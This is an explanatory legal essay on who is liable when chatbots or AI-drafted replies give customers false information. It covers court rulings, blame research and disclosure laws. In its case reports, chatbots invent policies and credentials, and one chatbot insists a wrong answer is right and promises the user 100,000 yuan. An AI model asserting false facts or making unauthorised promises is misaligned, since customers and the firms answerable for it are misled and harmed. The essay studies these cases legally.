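Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would free a firm from liability for its human agents too. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed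 out that the page the chatbot linked to had the correct rule, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but it never submitted them.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference between the price paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which it calculated as CA$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to CA$812.02. (The calculation appears to contain two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour.)

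According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), companies' legal exposure for chatbots "crystallized" with this decision. That is a lot of weight for a small-claims case, since the tribunal isn't a court, as Business Law Today notes, and its decisions don't bind other judges. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Low replied by asking what the missing contract terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer. An airline that submitted its terms might do better. Air Canada also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

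The result is less surprising than the publicity suggests. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

A higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result. In April 2025, a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, told a user that the company's two managing directors, known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had the qualification. In other answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist.

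The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided on its answers. The company also said that an outside developer had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the doctors' qualifications.

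The court still held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct. After the complaint, the company had a new instruction and a keyword filter added to the chatbot, and the false answers stopped. The court took this as showing that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot's answers. It also compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a user's answers, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the business behind it.

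The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay the association €260 in costs. Because an association brought the case under consumer law, no patient had to prove a loss. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm and Moffatt decisions as early signs that judges will treat chatbot answers like any other text on a website.

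A Munich court applied similar reasoning to search. Its decision of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026) prohibits Google from repeating false statements about a company. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the sources themselves, but the court rejected that argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google intends to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

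The Hangzhou Internet Court in China went the other way, dismissing a user's claim against the company that had developed and ran a general-purpose chatbot. The user had asked about a university, and the chatbot gave the wrong location for a campus. Its later replies maintained that the answer was right and included a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the court did not regard the promise as a legally meaningful intention. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court also found that the company had taken reasonable care by using common methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, as Liang notes in an article for the law firm Gowling WLG.

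The difference may have more to do with what the chatbots were for than with the countries. The developer of a general chatbot can't verify the address of every university, but a shop can be expected to know its own refund period. It is more reasonable for a customer to rely on the shop's answer, because the shop is the best available source.

### When a human agent sends the reply

All four cases concern software that gave its own answers. No published ruling appears to deal with an AI draft that a human agent sent to a customer. Such disputes are usually small, and the customer may never learn that an AI drafted the reply. They also raise fewer new legal questions, because a claim against the firm is usually easier when a human agent sent the reply.

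The Hamm court had to explain why an answer could be a company's conduct even though no person had decided to give it. When a human agent sends a draft, a person has decided to give the answer. Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate people for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Answering customers is the agent's work, so the rule covers a careless answer.

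The firm is liable if the agent who reviewed the draft was careless, even though it might argue that it took reasonable care by having a trained person review it. If the agent was careful but the only article on the screen gave the refund period as 60 days, the customer can argue that the firm was careless to leave the article up.

Outsourcing complicates this a little, because a firm is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor's employees. However, the reply went out in the firm's name through its support channel, so the customer can argue that the firm itself made the statement. German unfair-competition law goes further and makes a business answerable for violations by its staff and those it commissions. The Hamm judges cited that provision when they mentioned Aesthetify's outside developer.

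A customer may also want the firm to keep the promise instead of compensating her for a false statement. The doctrine of apparent authority can bind a firm to what its representative agrees to without permission, if the firm's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the representative had it. A firm that puts someone in its support chat to answer refund questions gives that impression.

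*The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply this established law to chatbots instead of waiting for new legislation. That is a sensible starting point, but the doctrine was developed for human representatives, and a court might hesitate to extend it to software. This difficulty does not arise with a human agent. The customer's belief must still be reasonable, and it is much easier to believe that a shop accepts returns for 60 days than that a chatbot may give 80% off a large order.

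### How much does the firm owe?

Compensation for a misrepresentation aims to put the customer in the position she would have been in without the false statement, so the amount can be small. Suppose the headphones cost $120 and the postage was $10. The customer asked on day 40, after the 30-day period had ended. If the agent had answered correctly, she would have kept the headphones and saved the postage, so her loss is $10, provided the firm sends the headphones back at its own expense.

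Another customer asks on day 25, reads that she has 60 days, and waits until day 40. She could have returned the headphones in time, so the same false sentence has cost her a $120 refund. (A court might deduct something if she keeps the headphones.)

| | Asked on day 40 | Asked on day 25, returned on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| With a correct answer | No refund and no postage | $120 refund |
| Compensation for the false statement | $10 | Up to $120 |
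| If the firm must keep its promise | $120 refund | $120 refund |

The first customer therefore has a strong argument that the firm must keep its promise. However, courts in common-law countries often ask what a customer gave in return for a new promise, which may be an obstacle because she had already paid for the headphones. She could reply that she posted them because of the promise. Consumer laws may give her other arguments, depending on where she lives.

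For most firms, litigating over $120 would cost far more than refunding it. It is harder to say who bears the cost when the same mistake reaches thousands of customers.

### Can the firm pass the cost to the vendor?

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the company deploying an AI and the company developing it can usually divide the risk by contract. Contracts for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and disclaim the accuracy of the output. Suppose a firm pays the vendor $50 a month for each of its 100 human agents, or $60,000 a year. If replies giving the wrong refund period cost the firm $80 for each of 2,000 customers, it loses $160,000. With a one-year cap, the firm would bear at least $100,000 of that even if the vendor were entirely at fault.

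The firm would also have to show that the vendor was at fault. If the draft relied on an old article that the firm had left up, the vendor can say that the software worked as intended. If the model invented the 60 days, the firm has a better argument, but the vendor may point to instructions that told agents to review every draft. The logs therefore matter in this dispute as well as in the customer's. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* advises firms to agree on the chatbot's limits with the vendor beforehand and to give staff a procedure for conflicting answers.

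Outsourcing the call centre adds a contract between the firm and a contractor. If that contract makes the contractor pay for its employees' mistakes, the contractor may end up paying for errors in AI drafts, even though the firm chose the software and only the firm can edit the articles the drafts are based on. A fairer contract would make the contractor pay for mistakes caused by careless checking and the firm pay for those caused by outdated articles.

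The customer doesn't have to wait for these companies to settle their contract disputes. If she sues more than one of them, how much she can collect from each can also depend on how the law divides liability. Suppose the loss is $100 and a court finds the vendor 60% at fault, the firm 30% and the customer 10%. Under proportionate liability, she can collect $60 from the vendor and $30 from the firm. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $90 from either. Where contributory negligence applies, she collects nothing because she was partly at fault.

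Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. In a support dispute, this would let the customer collect the full damages from the firm and leave the firm to pursue the vendor. A 2026 Colorado law instead divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, but it covers only certain discrimination claims over automated decisions and wouldn't apply to an ordinary refund dispute.

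#### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A customer with a claim under the directive could sue the vendor directly.

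Few support disputes will fall under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a refused refund or wasted postage. Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't use it to recover what it has paid to customers.

A draft with dangerous instructions might qualify. Suppose the AI recommends an unsuitable charger, the human agent sends the advice, and the headphones catch fire and burn the customer's desk. The customer would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The agent's failure to catch the mistake wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability to her, because the directive rules out such reductions for the acts of third parties. However, its recitals state that information as such is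 not a product, so it is arguable whether one false sentence makes the software defective.

The European Commission also proposed rules to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. For most wrong refund replies, European customers will still rely on contract and consumer law.

### When the person is answerable by law

Some people remain personally responsible for a message even if an AI drafted it. Doctors who send patients AI drafts still answer to their licensing bodies for the advice, and a patient may be able to sue the doctor as well as the hospital. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed and then defended a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

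Most support agents have no professional licence to lose, though some, such as licensed insurance agents, do. Agents without a licence also lack much of what comes with one. A doctor can refuse to send a draft on professional grounds, but an agent in the third week of a job may lack the knowledge and standing to do so.

Even a trained professional can have more responsibility than control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes an American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. The rule has stayed the same for decades, while computers have taken over more of the flying.

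### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though they had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, but the operators misread the situation and made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. News coverage nevertheless focused on human error.

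Her discussion of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, is closer to agent assist. Aviation authorities certify an autopilot if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When something goes wrong during the handover, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A vendor's instruction to review every draft can have the same effect. The software may produce wrong drafts without breaching the vendor's terms, while every wrong draft that reaches a customer looks like a failure of review.

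Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. The display wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered a dose, so the technicians could not have known about the overdoses. The manufacturer took the blame, partly for this reason and partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the accidents became public. Unlike the technicians, the human agent in the headphones case could have looked up the policy, but nothing on the screen suggested that this was necessary.

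The concept describes how people assign blame, which Elish distinguishes from legal liability. In customer support, the two can easily fall on different parties, as when the firm compensates the customer and then decides internally that the agent should have checked the reply.

### Whom do people blame?

Experiments seem to give conflicting answers. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, recruited 113 students and analysed 98 of their conversations. Each student had to agree with a partner on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and refused to agree in half of the conversations. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a messaging app that suggested short AI-written replies.

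When the conversation failed, students who had used WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, compared with 64.0% among those who had used the app with AI suggestions. The students with AI suggestions also trusted their partner more, but they did not take significantly more responsibility themselves. When the conversation succeeded, the suggestions made no clear difference to how students divided the credit.

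Students seem to have shifted some of the blame from the partner to the AI, the reverse of what Elish describes, even though the partner never used the AI's suggestions. The questionnaire let students in the AI group divide responsibility three ways and the others only two, so the extra option alone may have drawn some blame away from the partner.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, a later paper by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, suggests a similar effect on how people judge a sender. In two studies with 399 participants, people regarded messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

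Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found the opposite effect in four studies. About 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. In most versions the team made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and in one it made a minor filing error. Participants could not tell from the story who had caused the mistake. They divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100.

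Participants assigned the employee between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. They saw the AI as having less freedom to act independently, which explained part of the difference. None of the four studies was preregistered, but the effect appeared in all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as data loss or a scam with a cloned voice. About 36% assigned fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The jurors often moved part of the AI's share to the victim or the person using the AI, instead of assigning all of it to the company that had deployed the AI.

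| Experiment | What changed | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Hohenstein and Jung | The messaging app offered AI suggestions | The other person's share fell from 83.5% to 64.0% |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An AI replaced a human teammate | The remaining human's share rose by 7 to 14 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The AI could no longer bear fault | Blame moved to the victim or user in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation |

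These findings are compatible if an AI takes some blame off a person who would otherwise bear it alone, but less than a human colleague would. In that case, a customer who learns that an AI wrote the draft may be more forgiving towards the human agent. A manager may be harsher on an agent who sent a bad AI draft than on one who sent a colleague's bad template. These predictions are guesses, because none of the experiments involved a support agent sending an AI's draft to a customer.

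Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest a risk for the customer in the headphones case. People who can't blame the AI might decide that she should have read the returns policy. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected that kind of argument, but a manager deciding whether to offer a goodwill refund might accept it.

### Does pressing send make the agent responsible?

There is a reasonable case for holding the human agent responsible for a wrong reply that an AI drafted. The draft was harmless until the agent sent it, and the agent could have edited or ignored it. Reviewing replies is part of the agent's job. If agents could always blame the AI, they would have less reason to read what they send.

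But causing a mistake isn't enough to deserve blame for it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions that philosophers commonly require for moral responsibility: the person's action must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. Pressing send meets the first condition. Whether the agent meets the second depends on access to the current policy and enough time to read it. The agent also needs the authority to refuse a draft, because spotting an error does little good if the agent isn't allowed to correct it.

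Lack of time is often the main weakness in an agent's review of AI drafts. If an agent has to send 100 drafts a day but has time to check only 20, whoever set the workload has in effect decided that the other 80 will go out unchecked. It would be unfair to fault the agent afterwards for not checking one of those 80 against the policy.

Faas and colleagues also tested how choice affects a person's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone and choose how to respond when it ran into trouble. An AI left them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, although they could also reject them all. People with only one action available felt less responsible for a crash than people with more. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference.

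Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make a person look responsible without giving them a useful alternative. A support agent can in principle write a different reply, but that alternative is less real if every edited draft counts against the agent's targets or a supervisor asks why the agent isn't using the software.

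The same click can therefore deserve quite different judgments:

| The agent's situation | Who deserves most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The current policy was on the screen, and the agent had time to read it | The agent |
| The policy was in a searchable library, but the workload left only a few seconds per draft | Whoever set the workload |
| The only article available gave the old refund period | Whoever was supposed to update it |
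| The agent reported the error, and a manager said to follow the draft anyway | The manager |
| The agent knew that the draft was wrong and sent it to finish the chat | The agent, even under pressure |

Another useful check, which safety specialists call the substitution test, is to ask whether a competent colleague in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. Most of the physicians in the Biro exercise missed each planted error, so disciplining one of them would have done little to fix the cause.

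Luck also makes blame uneven. Two agents may send every draft unread, but one of them happens to get the incorrect draft about the headphones. If the firm acts only when a customer complains, it punishes just that agent, although both were equally careless.

The firm remains accountable to the customer for a wrong reply, even if no individual deserves much blame. Otherwise, excuses could leave nobody responsible, since the agent may point to the workload, the manager to the vendor, and the vendor to its instructions. An agent who discovers that a reply was wrong should still report it so that someone can warn the customer, and deserves blame for keeping quiet even if the original mistake was excusable.

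### What happens to the agent in practice

There appears to be no public record of a support firm disciplining a human agent for sending a wrong AI draft. It may still happen, because a lost bonus or a poor quality score rarely becomes public, and the firm may record the incident simply as an agent's error. In the Cursor case, a chatbot sent the invented policy itself, and the company's cofounder publicly blamed the bot. If an agent had clicked to send the same reply, the company could easily have called it human error.

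Employers tend to present human approval as a safeguard. In PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), Ben Griefer, president of Maverick Payments, argues that an AI should not issue the final ruling on a disputed high-value payment without a person signing off. The reason given is the cost of repeating a mistake across thousands of transactions. That is a good reason to involve a person who has the time and information to disagree, since a signature without these mainly adds someone to blame.

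A union that represents support staff could, for example, ask for an agreement that bars the firm from disciplining an agent for sending a wrong AI draft unless it shows that the agent had the current policy, enough time to read it and permission to depart from the draft. Employers might object that this makes ordinary carelessness hard to punish. But the firm sets the workload and keeps the logs, so it can show more easily than the agent what the agent could have done.

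The law also limits how much of the loss a firm can recover from the agent, and the limits vary by country. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed an employer to recover damages from an employee whose careless driving had injured a colleague. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in most cases. German courts base an employee's share on the degree of fault, and an employee who is only slightly careless pays nothing. A German agent who skimmed one plausible draft while busy would therefore probably not owe the firm the price of the headphones.

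## When does the law count a reply as human?

Several legal duties depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the reply, though a customer's claim for compensation seldom does. A firm may have to tell customers that they are dealing with software, connect them to a person, or let them challenge a decision that no person really made. Putting a human agent between the AI and the customer can remove some of these duties.

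No general standard sets how much a human agent must do for a reply to count as human. An agent who sends AI drafts without reading them would probably count as a person under California's new customer service law, but probably not under European rules on important decisions. The answer is unclear under a rule New York City has proposed.

To compare the laws, suppose a human agent at a retailer sends 40 replies in an afternoon, four in each of ten chats. The agent writes four of the 40 and sends the other 36 as unedited AI drafts, including the one that promises 60 days to return the headphones. The retailer has annual revenue of $2 billion and customers in California, New York City and Europe. Its logs record every click, but not whether the agent read the drafts.

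### California's right to reach a person

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be likely to take it for a human.

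Customers must have a simple way to ask for a human agent during business hours. The business then has to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits under 15 minutes each and an hour in total. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so the law will change less for firms that mostly answer emails.

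The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides direct customer service or support as the business's employee, contractor or representative. It doesn't mention drafts. If one of the ten customers had asked for a person, the agent in the example would seem to meet that request, even if the AI wrote every word. A prosecutor could argue that someone who sends drafts unread isn't providing customer service, but that would read a lot into the word "provides".

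The bill's main sponsor was a union, District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The law guarantees that a person is there but sets no requirements for what that person must be able to do. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gets past a chatbot may reach someone with no power to reverse a charge.

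It is less clear whether agent assist could itself be a "customer service chatbot". The law defines one as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs, and that a business uses for direct customer service or support. Drafting software fits much of this definition. But the duty to disclose protects a person "interacting with" the chatbot, and the customer in the example is interacting with the human agent, so the retailer probably doesn't have to disclose the drafts. Its position would be weaker if its software sent some replies automatically under the agent's name.

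Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text doesn't specify how to count violations. If an undisclosed chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, the business might owe up to $5,000 if that counts as one violation, or up to $9,995,000 if each customer counts separately.

The right to reach a person could also lead to more rubber-stamping. Suppose 300 customers an hour ask for a human agent, and each chat takes ten minutes. If agents handle three chats at once, the retailer needs 17 agents. If AI drafts let them handle six at once, it needs only nine. Both teams could meet the 15-minute target, but agents with six chats would have half as long to check each draft.

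### New York City's "substantially all"

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. The mayor's administration called it the first of its kind in the country (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*), although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The city's rule would reach further than California's law in one way, because it would apply to any company doing business in the city.

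The rule isn't law yet. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described it as proposed on 17 November, two days before the public hearing, and the city does not appear to have published a final version since. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said the timing would depend on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then have a transition period.

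New York City's draft rules would make it a deceptive trade practice for a business to use an automated system without clearly telling consumers at the start, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that businesses would also have to connect people quickly to a human agent when a chatbot can't help.

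Brinsa's closer reading suggests a less strict duty. The city would presume that a business is breaking the rule if it gives customers no way to reach a person, but the business could try to prove otherwise. Customers would be able to join the queue in one step, such as pressing 0, and would get an estimated wait. If nobody was available or the queue was unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, such as a callback within a stated time.

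To justify the rule, the city cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but a customer who disputes a charge still needs a person or system with the authority to refund the money.

The rule covers only systems in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. Whether that includes the 40 replies depends on what the city counts:

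| What the city counts | Share attributable to technology |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each reply | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| Who sent each reply | None |
| Who wrote each chat, if the agent's four replies are all in one chat | 100% in nine chats, none in the tenth |
| Who wrote each chat, if the agent's four replies are in four different chats | 100% in six chats, 75% in four |

"Substantially all" has no fixed meaning in American law. Some tax rules set the threshold at 85%, which the 90% in the first row would exceed, but those rules don't bind the city. California used the same phrase in a 2018 law against deceptive bots. The law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A draft sent unedited is at least partly the result of a person, since it would not go out without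 the agent's click.

Classifying each reply by who sent it seems to fit the city's proposal better. If the rule covered agent assist, the retailer would have to tell customers how to reach a person when they were already chatting with one. But the city wants to stop businesses from trapping customers in a "doom loop" of useless answers, and a customer who gets three irrelevant drafts in a row is still in that loop even if a human agent sent all three.

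The first violation would cost $525, the second $1,050 and each later one $3,500, and Brinsa adds that violators would owe restitution. Another provision, which may matter more to the customer with the headphones, would rule out reliance on technology as a defence to a violation of any law the department enforces. The retailer therefore couldn't blame the AI for the 60-day promise, however the city decides to count replies.

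### When a clinician reviews the message

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, sets a more explicit rule for health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law also exempts messages about administrative matters, such as appointments and bills.

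AB 3030 doesn't apply to the retailer, but suppose a nurse at a California clinic sends 40 replies about test results in the same way, 36 of them drafted by AI. None of the 36 needs a notice if the nurse reads and reviews every draft before sending it, but all of them do if the nurse sends them unread. The clinic's log could look the same in both cases.

The law doesn't set a minimum review time, specify what the provider has to check, or require the clinic to keep a record of the review. A provider who reads a draft and misses a dangerous mistake, as most physicians in the Biro exercise did, has still read and reviewed it, so the message can go out without a notice.

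The licence requirement makes the exemption harder to abuse. A receptionist's approval isn't enough, and a doctor or nurse who pretends to have read a message risks professional discipline.

### Does the AI interact "directly" with the customer?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains four transparency duties. Two apply to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their name, and two apply to deployers, the organisations that use it (DLA Piper, 2026). In customer support, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the firm.

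The provider must design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, though Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Greenberg Traurig (2026) mentions planned transitional relief for a separate duty to mark AI output.

Whether the Act requires the vendor to inform the customer depends mainly on the word "directly". Agent-assist software interacts with the human agent, who knows that it is software, and the customer receives a message from the agent. The vendor therefore probably doesn't have to inform the customer. The requirement also depends on what the system is intended to do, which is a matter of its design. On that reading, the 36 replies sent unedited would not make a drafting tool a chatbot, even if the agent read none of them, but a setting that lets the software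 send replies without a click probably would.

The Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and was to adopt them formally once translations were ready. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* says they explain what counts as a directly interactive system and give a chatbot as an example. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "directly" means, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* says the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

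Article 50 mentions human review in a different context. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to label it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig reads the draft guidelines to mean that a human "check" doesn't qualify and that the oversight has to be genuine and substantive, with clear accountability.

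This label doesn't apply to a private reply about headphones, because the reply isn't published to inform the public. But the reading gives "human review" a more specific meaning than California's AB 3030 does. A retailer that posted an AI-written warning about a dangerous charger might well need to meet that standard.

Vendors also have to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, and the Act has no general exemption for text that a person has reviewed. A draft could therefore carry such a mark even if the human agent checked every word. The customer would need software to read the mark.

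### Important decisions need more than a click

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a stricter test, but it covers far fewer replies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract. Even then, people can usually demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

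Most support replies aren't decisions of this kind. The message about the headphones gives the customer false information about the refund policy, but it doesn't decide whether she gets a refund, and $120 is probably too little to count as significant for most people. The GDPR gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. Suppose one of the 36 drafts sent unedited tells a customer that the retailer won't let him pay for a $3,000 computer in instalments. If the AI chose that answer and the agent just passed it on, Article 22 may apply even though a person clicked send.

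Under guidelines that European privacy regulators finalized in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. For the role to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An agent who sees only the draft refusal, or who needs a manager's approval to overrule it, would probably not qualify.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a low score, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants might get no explanation of the score, because the bank might be unable to give one and the agency would not have to.

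Having a human agent at the end of the process may not be enough to make a decision human. If a vendor calculates a risk score and the retailer's agents nearly always follow it, the vendor may be making the decision. But the SCHUFA case involved a score passed from one company to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when the retailer's own software both recommends a refusal and drafts the message.

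Agents who agree with most of the AI's proposed refusals may still have influence, since the refusals may simply be good. The share of wrong refusals that agents stop would be better evidence, because agents who exercise real judgment should catch many of them.

A UK statute passed in 2025 has a similar test. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law doesn't define "meaningful" or specify how much reading and thinking would be enough, although ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement qualify. Forwarding an AI-drafted refusal unread would almost certainly not qualify. If a significant decision has no meaningful human involvement, the firm can often still make it, but it has to inform the customer and allow them to comment, get a person to intervene and contest the outcome.

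### The 40 replies under each law

The table applies each rule to the retailer's agent, except for AB 3030, where a clinic replaces the retailer. The last column shows what remains unsettled.

| Rule | What matters | Result for the 36 unedited sends | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609: disclosure | Whether the customer is interacting with a chatbot | Probably no notice | Whether drafting software can be a chatbot |
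| AB 1609: access to a person | Whether a natural person provides the service | Probably satisfied | Whether sending drafts unread is providing service |
| New York City's proposal | Whether technology does substantially all of the communicating | Covered if authorship counts, not covered if sending counts | Almost everything, including the final text |
| AB 3030 (clinicians) | Whether a licensed provider read and reviewed the message | No notice if the provider did, a notice if not | How thorough the review must be |
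| AI Act, Article 50 | Whether the vendor intends the system to interact directly with people | Probably no notice | Whether a person who only clicks makes the interaction indirect |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person had real influence on a significant decision | Headphones: probably outside the rule. Credit refusal: probably covered if the agent only forwarded it | How SCHUFA applies within one firm |
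| UK test | Whether human involvement in a significant decision was meaningful | Much the same as under the GDPR | Where "meaningful" begins |

Suppose a second agent also sent 36 of 40 replies unedited, but checked each one against the policy. Both agents would probably get the same result under AB 1609 and the AI Act. New York would also treat them alike, whichever way it counted. Only AB 3030, the GDPR and the UK test could distinguish careful reviewing from just clicking send, and for these the firm would need evidence that its logs don't contain.

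### Do exemptions reward nominal reviewers?

Under an exemption for human review, a business can save money by assigning a reviewer but giving them no time to read. If a reviewer costs $18 an hour, a three-second click costs 1.5 cents and a 30-second check costs 15 cents. Over a million messages, the clicks cost $15,000 and the checks cost $150,000. If the law treats both as review and nobody can tell them apart afterwards, the business saves $135,000 by choosing the click.

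Customers may also be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with an openly automated system. A patient who sees an AI notice may check surprising advice with someone else. If a nurse sends the same message without reading it or including the notice, the patient has good reason to think the nurse vouches for it.

New York City had the same problem with a 2021 law that required bias audits for hiring software that would "substantially assist or replace" people's discretion. In 2022, the department now proposing the customer service rule suggested a much narrower test. According to *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) by CDT, a digital rights advocacy group, the software's output would have to be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule conclusions based on other factors. CDT called this "unjustifiably narrower" than the law. An employer could let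 software strongly influence its choices and still avoid the audit by giving another criterion equal weight. The final 2023 rule kept the narrow test.

Still, the case for exemptions is stronger than it may seem. If careful review brought no legal benefit, a clinic would have one less reason to pay for it. If every message that involved AI carried a notice, patients couldn't use it to tell whether a doctor had thoroughly checked the draft or nobody had read it. Businesses that lose enough staff time to wrong replies also have a reason to check drafts with or without an exemption.

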